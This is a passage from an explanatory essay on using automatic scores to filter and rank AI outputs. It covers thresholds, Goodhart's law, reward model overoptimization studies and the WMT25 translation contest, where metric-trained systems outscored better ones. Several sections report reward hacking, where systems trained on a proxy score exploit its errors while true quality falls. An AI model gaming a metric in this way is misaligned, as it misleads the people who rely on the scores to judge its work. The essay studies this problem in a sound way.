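She should also set the threshold loosely. The middle of the range usually contains many outputs that the score can't rank reliably, and a strict threshold discards the good ones among them. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had merged 73.5% of a set of AI-written changes. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style. A rule that discarded every change with a new warning would have thrown out many changes that developers accepted.

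A project can publish two thresholds when its users need different standards. In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) used machine translation to put 1,747 mathematics problems into 108 languages. They could not check so many translations by hand, so a program translated each one back and compared the result with the original. The main collection keeps translations that score at least 0.625 out of 1, which suits people who need wide coverage. People who can't tolerate errors can use a smaller, high-quality version that requires at least 0.85.

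A third condition is that nobody trains the system to raise its score, because the filter's error rates apply only to the kind of outputs on which they were measured. The opening example assumed that the filter passes 20% of the useless outputs. If developers then tune the system until 60% of its useless outputs pass, the filter keeps 570 of them along with the 45 useful ones. The expert has to read 615 outputs, and 7% of the outputs that pass are useful, barely more than the 5% before filtering.

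Protein designers break this rule with some success. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) describes a system that uses AlphaFold2 to create the designs, and reports that between 10% and 100% of them worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. A score that reflects real physical structure may be harder to exploit than one that counts matching words. Anthropic's experiment still showed a small sign of the problem. Its models had improved and chosen designs using three structure predictors. When Shanehsazzadeh scored the finished designs again, those three predictors had an average precision of 0.52 at separating binders from the rest, against about 0.31 for chance. Seven predictors that had not been used in the ranking achieved 0.57. Selecting by a score narrows its range, so the difference doesn't prove that the designs exploited the predictors' errors,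 but a score that the system hasn't optimized for is a better check.

Finally, an expert has to read some of the rejects, and a small sample can easily miss the useful ones. In the opening example, if she reads 50 of the 765 rejects at random, there is a 71% chance that she finds none of the five useful ones. Finding none would also be compatible, at the 95% level, with about 43 useful outputs among the rejects, nearly as many as the filter passed. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of the rejects are useful, she would need to read close to 300.

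That would use up about 40% of the 765 readings the filter saves on this batch. The extra reading is much easier to manage if the filter will run every night for a year, because she can spread it over many batches. Known good outputs are the more efficient check, since each one tests the false-reject rate directly. But they only represent the kinds of good output she already knows about, and she finds the others by reading rejects.

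### Why unusual outputs are most at risk

A filter can perform well overall but poorly on a small group of outputs. Suppose that 45 of the 50 useful outputs are conventional and five are unusual, and the filter keeps 43 of the conventional ones and two of the unusual ones. It keeps 90% of the useful outputs, but if each unusual output is worth ten times as much as a conventional one, it loses about a third of the total value.

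People build most metrics from examples of good work, so a new kind of good work tends to get a low score. For example, BLEU gave no credit for "voted down", and the test that required a function called `get_annotation` rejected solutions for differing from the original developer's. In both cases the score measures resemblance to one good answer, so an output that is better in an unexpected way can lose as many points as a bad one.

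A low score can also mean that the program analysed the output incorrectly. When Bennett and colleagues first tried AlphaFold2 on five binders whose structures were already known, it predicted that two of them, LCB1 and LCB3, would not attach to their target, the spike protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. Both do attach, but AlphaFold2 had modelled a long loop in the spike protein incorrectly. The team could correct this by supplying the target's known structure and a starting guess for the binder's position, but only because laboratory work had already shown that the prediction was wrong.

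The same thing happened in Anthropic's experiment. Scores for designs against SpCas9, a large gene-editing enzyme, were close to zero because most of the predictions failed to resolve the enzyme's structure. Many scores for a second target, latent GDF-8, were also close to zero. Yet some designs did bind SpCas9, and 14 of 60 bound latent GDF-8. A single cut-off for all targets would have removed nearly every SpCas9 design and many of the latent GDF-8 designs. The models avoided this by ranking designs separately for each target and delivering 30 per target, however low the scores were.

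The editor could similarly keep the best few summaries of each type of meeting instead of applying one threshold to all. She could also send any summary the program has trouble processing straight to a person, and fill one of her ten places each night with a random reject. In the bell-curve model, she loses almost nothing by replacing the tenth-ranked summary with a random one, and over a year she would read about 365 rejects.

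Without such a rule, the filter's mistakes are hard to discover in ordinary use. The editor sees only the summaries that passed, and if most of them are decent, she has no reason to doubt the filter. If she then uses her favourites to test or adjust it, those examples will include few of the unusual summaries it discards, and each check will make it look more reliable than it is.

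## What happens when systems are trained to raise the score?

If developers adjust the newspaper's summarising program until its summaries score higher, part of the gain may come from better summaries and part from whatever else the metric rewards. The score can't show how much comes from each.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described this problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). British officials had found a stable statistical relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, and they hoped to control the amount of money by setting interest rates. The relationship broke down soon after they began to rely on it. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The usual wording today, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes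 a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who applied the idea to British universities in 1997.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a number to make social decisions, he wrote, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' test gains, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

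Goodhart's law describes how a measure loses its connection with what people care about. Campbell's law adds that the activity itself can get worse. The editor's score might stop predicting which summaries are good while the summaries stay as useful as before, or the summaries might get worse as the score rises.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

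- Regressional: the highest score usually owes something to a lucky error, as with the editor's top-scoring summary.
- Extremal: very high scores come from unusual outputs, for which the normal link between score and quality no longer holds.
- Causal: the score and quality go together without the score's causing quality, so raising the score directly doesn't help.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own find out what the score rewards and supply it.

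Selecting from a fixed batch mainly involves the first two, but training can bring in the others. Suppose good summaries of council meetings tend to contain numbers, because careful writers report the votes, and a learned metric gives higher scores to summaries that contain them. Numbers are a reasonable clue to quality in a batch of existing summaries. But a program trained to raise the score can put numbers into every summary, whether or not they matter, and then they no longer help identify the good ones.

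### How quality peaks and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline for reward models, which are metrics that learn from human preferences. To find where quality begins to fall, they needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings would have cost too much. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

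They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developers adjust the language model itself so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores. To compare the two, the team measured how far each had moved the answers away from those the original model would give. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer from the optimized system, it takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and it averages these logarithms. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on n:

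KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score's improvement over the original model closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β determines how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the proxy, and researchers estimate them from the data. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which has different values of α and β and also has a peak.

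With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values, best-of-n selection gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 3.24 | 0.61 |

True quality peaks when the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from about 150 answers. Choosing from 10,000 gives a slightly worse answer than choosing from ten, but a much higher proxy score, because a larger set nearly always has a higher top score. The proxy score rises steadily past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to stop adding answers.

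Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the decline. The team also tried a common precaution, subtracting from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In their experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping the training early and did not give better answers for the same distance from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that when a proxy's errors have heavy enough tails, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score even under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original.

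The gold model is still a program, so these curves don't show that people would have seen the same decline. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already tested this with people in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). They trained summarising programs against a reward model, with KL penalties of different sizes to limit how far each program could move from the original. They then asked people to compare the summaries with ones written by humans. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, as the reward model predicted. As optimisation went further, the predicted preference kept rising but people's actual preference fell, and the most heavily optimised summaries were barely grammatical. When the team used ROUGE, the word-matching metric, for best-of-n selection, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

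*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in systems that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Quality again rose and then fell, in some cases before the system had gone through its training data once. Developers can't avoid the problem just by removing the reward model, because the preferences are also a limited sample of what people want.

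### AutoRank and the translation contest of 2025

In laboratory studies researchers can choose how hard to optimize, but in a contest dozens of teams optimize as hard as they can. The 2025 edition of WMT's yearly translation contest showed how far automatic scores and human ratings could differ under those conditions. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Competing teams submitted 36, and the organisers added the rest, including well-known language models and online translation services.

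The organisers could not afford human ratings for every system, so they first ranked them all with AutoRank, a score that combined five metrics. Two were AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, given a set of instructions called GEMBA. The other three were programs trained on human ratings: MetricX and xCOMET, which can compare a translation with a reference, and CometKiwi, which uses only the source text and the translation.

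To put the five on a common scale, the organisers took each system's average score on a metric, subtracted the score of the median system, and divided by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile:

z = (score − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

Using the 25th percentile instead of the worst score stops one very poor system from compressing the differences between the others. The organisers then averaged the five values of z with equal weights and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the other metrics work, they used only chrF++, which matches runs of characters and words against a reference.

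About 18 systems per language pair went on to human rating. The organisers chose the eight with the best AutoRank among the "constrained" systems (open models with at most 20 billion parameters), then filled the remaining places with the best-ranked of the other systems. Between 9 and 25 systems, depending on the language pair, missed the cut and kept their automatic rank as their official result. AutoRank was therefore a filter for the systems that passed, but it determined the final result for the others, and the contest could not show whether it had excluded a good one.

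AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with only 7 billion parameters, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. The human raters disagreed and placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group of machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain the difference. Its developers used a kind of reinforcement learning in which the system writes several translations of the same text, a metric scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from a larger version of xCOMET and from GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. AutoRank included metrics closely related to both. The organisers had already warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some teams had used GEMBA itself as a training reward. They had included GEMBA in AutoRank partly to offset the advantage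 of systems tuned on older metrics.

### Where the automatic leader did well

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a very good system. These are the average human ratings, out of 100, for some of the languages into which it translated from English. Its AutoRank was 1.0 in every row:

| Language | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini's AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 4.0 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 4.4 |
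| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 5.8 |

In Chinese, it beat both Gemini and the professional human translation, and only Algharb did better. In Korean, which professional translators rated on a different scale, it had the best average of any machine system, though its lead over Gemini could be due to chance. Across all 16 pairs, its median rank among the machine systems was fourth, and it was the best constrained system in ten.

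A translation researcher examined part of the Serbian results more closely. She marked every error, as well as unusually idiomatic passages, in 40 documents, each translated by eight systems and a human. Only 15 of the translated passages had no errors. Gemini produced seven of these, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and the human translator three.

Training on metrics did not stop this system from producing translations that people liked, and may well have helped. Its median rank of fourth is impressive against far larger models. AutoRank's error was mainly in how it ranked this system against the other good ones, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing between them.

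### Egyptian Arabic

For Egyptian Arabic, the system with the best AutoRank had a human rating of 3.2, while GPT-4.1, with an AutoRank of 6.7, had 77.0. Most of that gap probably has a cause other than Goodhart's law, although the result looks like an extreme case of it.

Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect the contest required, and the raters counted this as a failed translation. Many Egyptians can read standard Arabic, so a rating of 3.2 doesn't mean the text was unintelligible.

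The scores below show why AutoRank missed the problem. The last column applies AutoRank's formula to the figures in the preliminary ranking, to show how much each metric contributed to the result:

| | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 | Lead on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.534 | Shy-hunyuan-MT by 0.94 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.265 | Shy-hunyuan-MT by 0.73 |
| MetricX (nearer zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.8 | Shy-hunyuan-MT by 0.50 |
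| AI judge: Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 | GPT-4.1 by 0.10 |
| AI judge: GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 | GPT-4.1 by 0.32 |
| Human raters | 3.2 | 77.0 | |

Metrics like CometKiwi usually aren't given the target language, so they can't penalize a translation for being in the wrong one. GEMBA's instructions do name the language. Both AI judges preferred GPT-4.1, but by 2 and 9 points, compared with 74 for the human raters, and one of the two was scoring its own translations. When AutoRank averaged the five scores, the competing system's large leads on the trained metrics outweighed GPT-4.1's small leads with the judges.

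A system can get such a low rating without being trained on metrics. The organisers had added AyaExpanse-8B, a general-purpose open model, and an anonymous online translation service, which got 2.0 and 1.7. Nine of the 18 machine systems that people rated in Egyptian Arabic scored below 4. The other languages are a better guide to how far training on metrics may have distorted AutoRank's rankings. In the eleven other pairs that people rated out of 100, leaving aside Bhojpuri and Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT was on average 3.5 points behind Gemini, although AutoRank had placed it ahead in all eleven.

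Training doesn't fully explain even that gap, because a weak metric can pick the wrong winner without being related to the system's reward. AutoRank also ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in Maasai, where it used only chrF++, which is unrelated to that reward. Human raters scored four other machine systems higher, and their average rating was below 10 for every system and for the human translation.

The two problems can also combine. One team built its entry, CommandA-WMT, by tuning the general model Command A on pairs of better and worse translations. It also used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a system writes several candidates and typically keeps the one that a metric scores as most similar, on average, to all the others. In the eight language pairs where people rated both models, the tuned model had a better AutoRank in all eight and a better human rating in six. The exceptions were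 Czech to German, where its human rating was about a point lower, and Egyptian Arabic, where the human rating fell from 74.0 to 34.6 while AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1. A drift towards standard Arabic, which the metrics did not penalise, would explain both changes in Egyptian Arabic.

The original Command A had the second-best human rating of any machine system in Egyptian Arabic, but it barely qualified for human evaluation. Its AutoRank in the preliminary ranking was 8.3, and the next system, at 8.4, was excluded. If there had been one fewer place in the human evaluation, Command A's official result would have been about fifteenth.

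### The contest of 2026

The organisers changed the rules the following year. In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all the systems and that metrics would no longer decide which ones to drop. The contest rules (WMT, 2026) still let the organisers remove obviously broken systems and, if they received extremely many entries, the worst of the unconstrained ones. Evaluating so many systems by hand was feasible partly because the organisers planned to collect fewer and fewer ratings for those that were doing badly. They also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

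In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) calculated results for 16 of the language pairs and 44 systems from the human ratings that the organisers released. This is a contestant's analysis, not the official ranking. Translations that people had written from scratch came first, whether the team averaged over passages or whole documents. The six strongest contestants were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and four systems built for translation (TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT). Lumen's developers had also used reinforcement learning, according to *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), so the technique doesn't prevent a system from getting high human ratings.

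The 2026 contest had no automatic ranking, so there is no automatic leader to compare with the human one. The entry by Kanojia and colleagues is still a good test of what happens when metrics are used to choose outputs. They were building substitute references for languages that had no human translation. Seven models, with varying instructions, produced up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents. A program excluded translations in the wrong language or with a damaged layout, then chose one per document, mainly by MetricX score. They entered the resulting collection in the contest as a system, and it came thirteenth when the team averaged over passages and twentieth when they averaged over documents.

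That middling result averages two very different groups. On 4,912 passages, the program had chosen a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and people rated these within about two points of the six strongest contestants. On the other 2,541, it had chosen a translation by one of five smaller open models, and people rated these 14 to 17 points below all six. The passages in the second group were no harder, since Gemini's own entry averaged 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second. MetricX had therefore given high scores to thousands of translations that people considered clearly worse than those of the leading systems.

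Google's TranslateGemma, the model the program chose most often, supplied 809 of the documents. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that included a version of MetricX (Finkelstein and colleagues, *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Some of its high scores may therefore reflect what it learned about the metric. This can't be the whole explanation, because the program also chose several hundred translations by other open models.

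### Does combining metrics solve the problem?

AutoRank was based partly on the idea that developers would find it harder to game five metrics at once than to game one. The organisers already doubted that this would be enough, because the trained metrics tend to agree with one another.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues use the term metric interference for what happens when developers tune a system with a metric and then evaluate it with the same metric or a related one. They found that two common practices, using a metric to choose training data and using it to choose among a system's candidate translations, distorted the scores of individual translations, even on metrics that the developers had not used. It is therefore not safe to tune a system on one metric and report its score on a similar one. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*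 (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag had compared metric scores with human ratings and found that when one trained metric was used to choose the translations, the other trained metrics overrated them as well.

The metrics affect each other because they share errors. Many of them learned from the same human ratings, using similar language models. If k metrics have errors of the same size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the error of their average has a standard deviation of

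σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five metrics cuts the error by 55% if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the error by only 8%, and adding more metrics of the same kind could not raise the reduction above about 11%. A system trained on one of these metrics will learn to exploit the error they share, which averaging does not remove.

When Kanojia and colleagues were choosing their translations, the three metrics they considered agreed closely over the whole pool of candidates, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. They agreed because all three could tell usable translations from broken ones. But when the team compared the metrics with human ratings from the 2025 contest, all three combined ranked the systems slightly less accurately than MetricX alone (0.26 against 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), because the two weaker metrics added more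 error than information.

The team's first selection method combined the rankings of two metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi. A language-detection program flagged 154 of the 3,277 translations the method chose as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms involving Indonesian, but most of the rest were fluent text in a neighbouring language. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. A later method that used three metrics still chose 131 flagged translations. Adding a penalty for the wrong language reduced that number to zero and barely worsened the MetricX score.

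Combining metrics helps in some conditions. Human raters in the study by Kovacs and colleagues preferred translations chosen by several metrics together to those chosen by one. Pombal and colleagues developed a method that corrects scores for interference, and on translations from the 2024 contest it ranked systems more accurately than that year's version of AutoRank. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a gold model but used several proxies, and either gave each answer the lowest proxy score or subtracted a penalty when the proxies disagreed. With best-of-n selection, the decline in quality almost disappeared.

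That remedy works only if at least one of the proxies penalises the fault. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found cases where none did, because all the reward models made the same mistake. It also found that combining reward models worked better when they were built on separately trained language models than when they shared a starting point. The same problem appeared in Egyptian Arabic, where all five metrics in AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT above the median system, while GPT-4.1 was below the median on CometKiwi. So Shy-hunyuan-MT would still have been ahead of GPT-4.1 if the organisers had used each system's lowest score on the common scale instead of the average.

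A metric can also influence an evaluation through the references. On passages that had both kinds of reference, character matching against the references Kanojia and colleagues built ranked systems about as well as matching against human references. But GPT-5.5 had written 23% of the references they built, and it scored highest against them, while people placed it eighth. A buyer who combined this score with others based on the same references would count GPT-5.5's advantage several times.

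### When a whole field trains on the same metrics

Many translation teams have spent years tuning on the same few metrics, and these metrics have lost much of their value for comparing good systems. *Hy-MT3* reproduces 2026 results in which the larger xCOMET, which Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained on, had a system-level agreement with people of 0.822 and an item-level agreement of 0.540. The much older and simpler chrF did better at both levels. An early version of CometKiwi, which many teams had used to filter training data, came last of the metrics listed, with 0.724 and 0.426, though it had no reference translation to compare against.

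Training may explain the poor agreement, but so may the long, difficult texts in many languages. But chrF was used on the same texts, and few teams train on it. *North Small Translate* (2026) gives the poor agreement as Cohere's reason for abandoning xCOMET and MetricX. Cohere evaluates its system with an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Tencent also uses AI judges as its main measure in *Hy-MT3*.

AI judges agree with people much better than the older metrics do, but developers can also train systems on them, and at least some did in 2025. Those systems might learn preferences that people don't share. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge from the 2026 contest that gave machine translations corrected by humans an average rank of 1.3, the best of all, and translations written from scratch by humans an average rank of 13.3. People ranked the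 translations from scratch first in the calculation by Kanojia and colleagues, though it covers a different set of language pairs.

The FACET paper suggests that its judge may favour polished text, or may favour translations that follow the structure of the source over the freer choices of a human translator. If the second explanation is right, a system trained to raise this judge's score would learn to translate more literally. Its score would rise while its translations became less like the ones people rated highest.

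## Is expert judgement a better standard than a score?

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas for most of a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. This is a good reason to question how researchers usually test a metric, which is to count any disagreement with an expert as the metric's mistake.

### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered the early evidence on two ways of predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and reaches a conclusion, while in mechanical prediction a fixed rule combines the facts, sometimes just by counting the favourable ones. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*,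 write that about 20 comparisons existed by 1954 and that mechanical prediction did at least as well as the experts in every one. Meehl had originally counted one study in the experts' favour, but it contained a statistical error.

One of the comparisons, from 1943, tested counsellors against a formula at predicting the grades of first-year college students. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score, school record, several other test results and an eight-page questionnaire, and they also interviewed the student. The formula used only the aptitude score and the school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

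Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, collected 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies. In most studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl add that training and experience made little difference. They found nothing in common among the eight exceptions and attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information.

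Even a crude formula can do better than most experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers tried to pick out the 30 firms in a list of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 44.4 firms correctly. Sorting the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 48 right, and only nine of the officers did better.

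### Why the formulas do better

A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, and a person often doesn't. Researchers can measure what this costs by fitting a formula to an expert's own past judgements. The fitted formula reproduces the average weight the expert gave each fact, and the researchers then use it in the expert's place. Dawes reports how such copies did in several studies, along with formulas whose weights nobody had tried to get right. The figures are average correlations with the outcome:

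| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The copies did better than the judges in every row, although they contained only the judges' own weights. The researchers fixed only the direction of each random weight, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. In the last row, the judges were a university's admissions committee, and the formula combined a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Dawes could compare the committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students, so the 0.19 is very uncertain.

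The exact weights matter so little because different weightings of the same facts mostly produce similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. When scores follow bell curves, two formulas with that correlation still rank about one pair in five in opposite orders. The choice of weights therefore has little effect on how well a formula sorts hundreds of applicants, but it can easily change which of two summaries wins, as it did with the council summaries.

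Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that formulas win almost by definition once people agree to judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that a prisoner will break parole, and y is 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. The penalty for each forecast is (p − y)². Among prisoners whose records are identical, a share q break parole. If the forecaster's predictions for them have an average of m and a variance of v, and the variation has nothing to do with who breaks parole, the average penalty is

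q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + v

No forecaster can avoid the first term using the record alone. The second term comes from the forecaster's bias and the third from inconsistency. The best forecast is therefore q every time, and q can be estimated directly from a table of past cases. If q is 0.7, that forecast has an average penalty of 0.21. An expert whose forecasts average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.25, the same as someone who forecasts 0.5 for every prisoner.

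An expert's variation can help if it comes from noticing something that isn't in the record. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but said somebody should still count how often they are right when they overrule the table. In most of the studies, the experts' extra knowledge did not make up for their errors.

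Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing and reading the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, graded several features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' grades for the separate features did predict survival.

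### How much experts disagree

Experts also differ from one another. In the 2025 WMT translation contest, Kocmi and colleagues had all the annotators for a language pair rate one shared set of translations. The correlation between two annotators averaged anywhere from 0.17 to 0.96, depending on the language:

| Translation from English into | Annotators | Correlation between annotators | Lowest and highest system averages |
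|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 and 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5 and 87.5 |
| Italian | 7 | 0.51 | 53.4 and 79.4 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 and 89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 and 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 and 9.8 |

The low figures in Japanese and Chinese are more likely due to similarity between the systems than to a lack of skill, because those annotators were professional translators or linguists with experience of this work. Annotators agreed closely where some systems had failed completely and others had done well, and much less where all the systems were similar (see the last column), so range restriction affects experts as well as metrics.

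How ratings are collected also affects how closely experts agree. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated Japanese translations from 0 to 100, and two translators' ratings of the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average. With clearer instructions and a description of what each part of the scale meant, the difference fell to 13.4. In a larger trial with other translators, showing three translations side by side instead of one at a time reduced the difference from 20.0 to 17.0 and the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54.

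Peer review is a harder case, because the experts' decisions affect people's careers. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, secretly sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of them. If both had accepted the same number at random, they would be expected to disagree on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. On 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject.

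The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a 2014 trial at the same conference with similar results, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Software reviewers are not much more consistent, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their own projects had already merged.

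### Predicting an outcome and judging usefulness

Meehl's comparisons are a strong case against trusting an expert simply for being an expert. They do not show that BLEU or an AI judge should choose a summary for the editor, because her problem differs from those comparisons in several ways.

These studies all had an outcome to check the predictions against, such as whether a firm went bankrupt. Recht points out that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and considered experts indispensable for open-ended ones. Often the only record of whether a summary was useful is what its readers say about it. Without an outcome, nobody can fit a formula's weights or show that the formula does better than an editor.

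Universities want to admit students who will flourish over a whole career, which nobody can measure at the time. Dawes argued that they should still add up the facts that probably matter, since this works better than intuition wherever the results can be checked. This is reasonable when each fact always counts in the same direction, as good grades do for a student. The qualities of a summary are less consistent, since the detail that a lawyer needs can get in the way of a resident who only wants to know the result.

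Many of the successful formulas also depended on experts for their inputs. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electric shock treatment. It combined 30 items from the patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of which required a lot of interpretation. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, while the psychiatric staff were right about 45% of the time. Studies like this are good evidence for letting a program add up experts' ratings, but much weaker evidence for a metric that counts matching words, because no expert has read the output.

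Nobody was optimizing against the formulas. A prisoner can't change his age or his past offences to get a better score on a parole table, but a summarising program trained on a metric can change every word it writes. Even without such optimization, Recht notes, statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and medical risk formulas can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

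Dawes would still have objected to a system in which a score filters and an expert chooses. He knew of four universities that used formulas for admissions, and all four used them only to screen applicants before people made the final selection. He cited this as resistance to the evidence. If the people making the final choice have only the figures that went into the formula, he was probably right. The editor has more information, because she reads the summaries and knows what the page is for. But the studies are a reason for her to check whether her choices do better than the top-scoring summary.

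For some kinds of work, an evaluator could check a judgement of usefulness against an outcome, such as whether programmers still use a piece of code a year later, how many copies a book sells, or whether another laboratory can repeat a scientific result. Given enough past cases, a formula may well predict these outcomes better than an expert can. A newspaper could test what readers had learned from its old summaries and fit a formula to the results. These outcomes are still only partial measures of usefulness, since a book can sell well and disappoint most of its buyers.

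### Research ideas before and after the work

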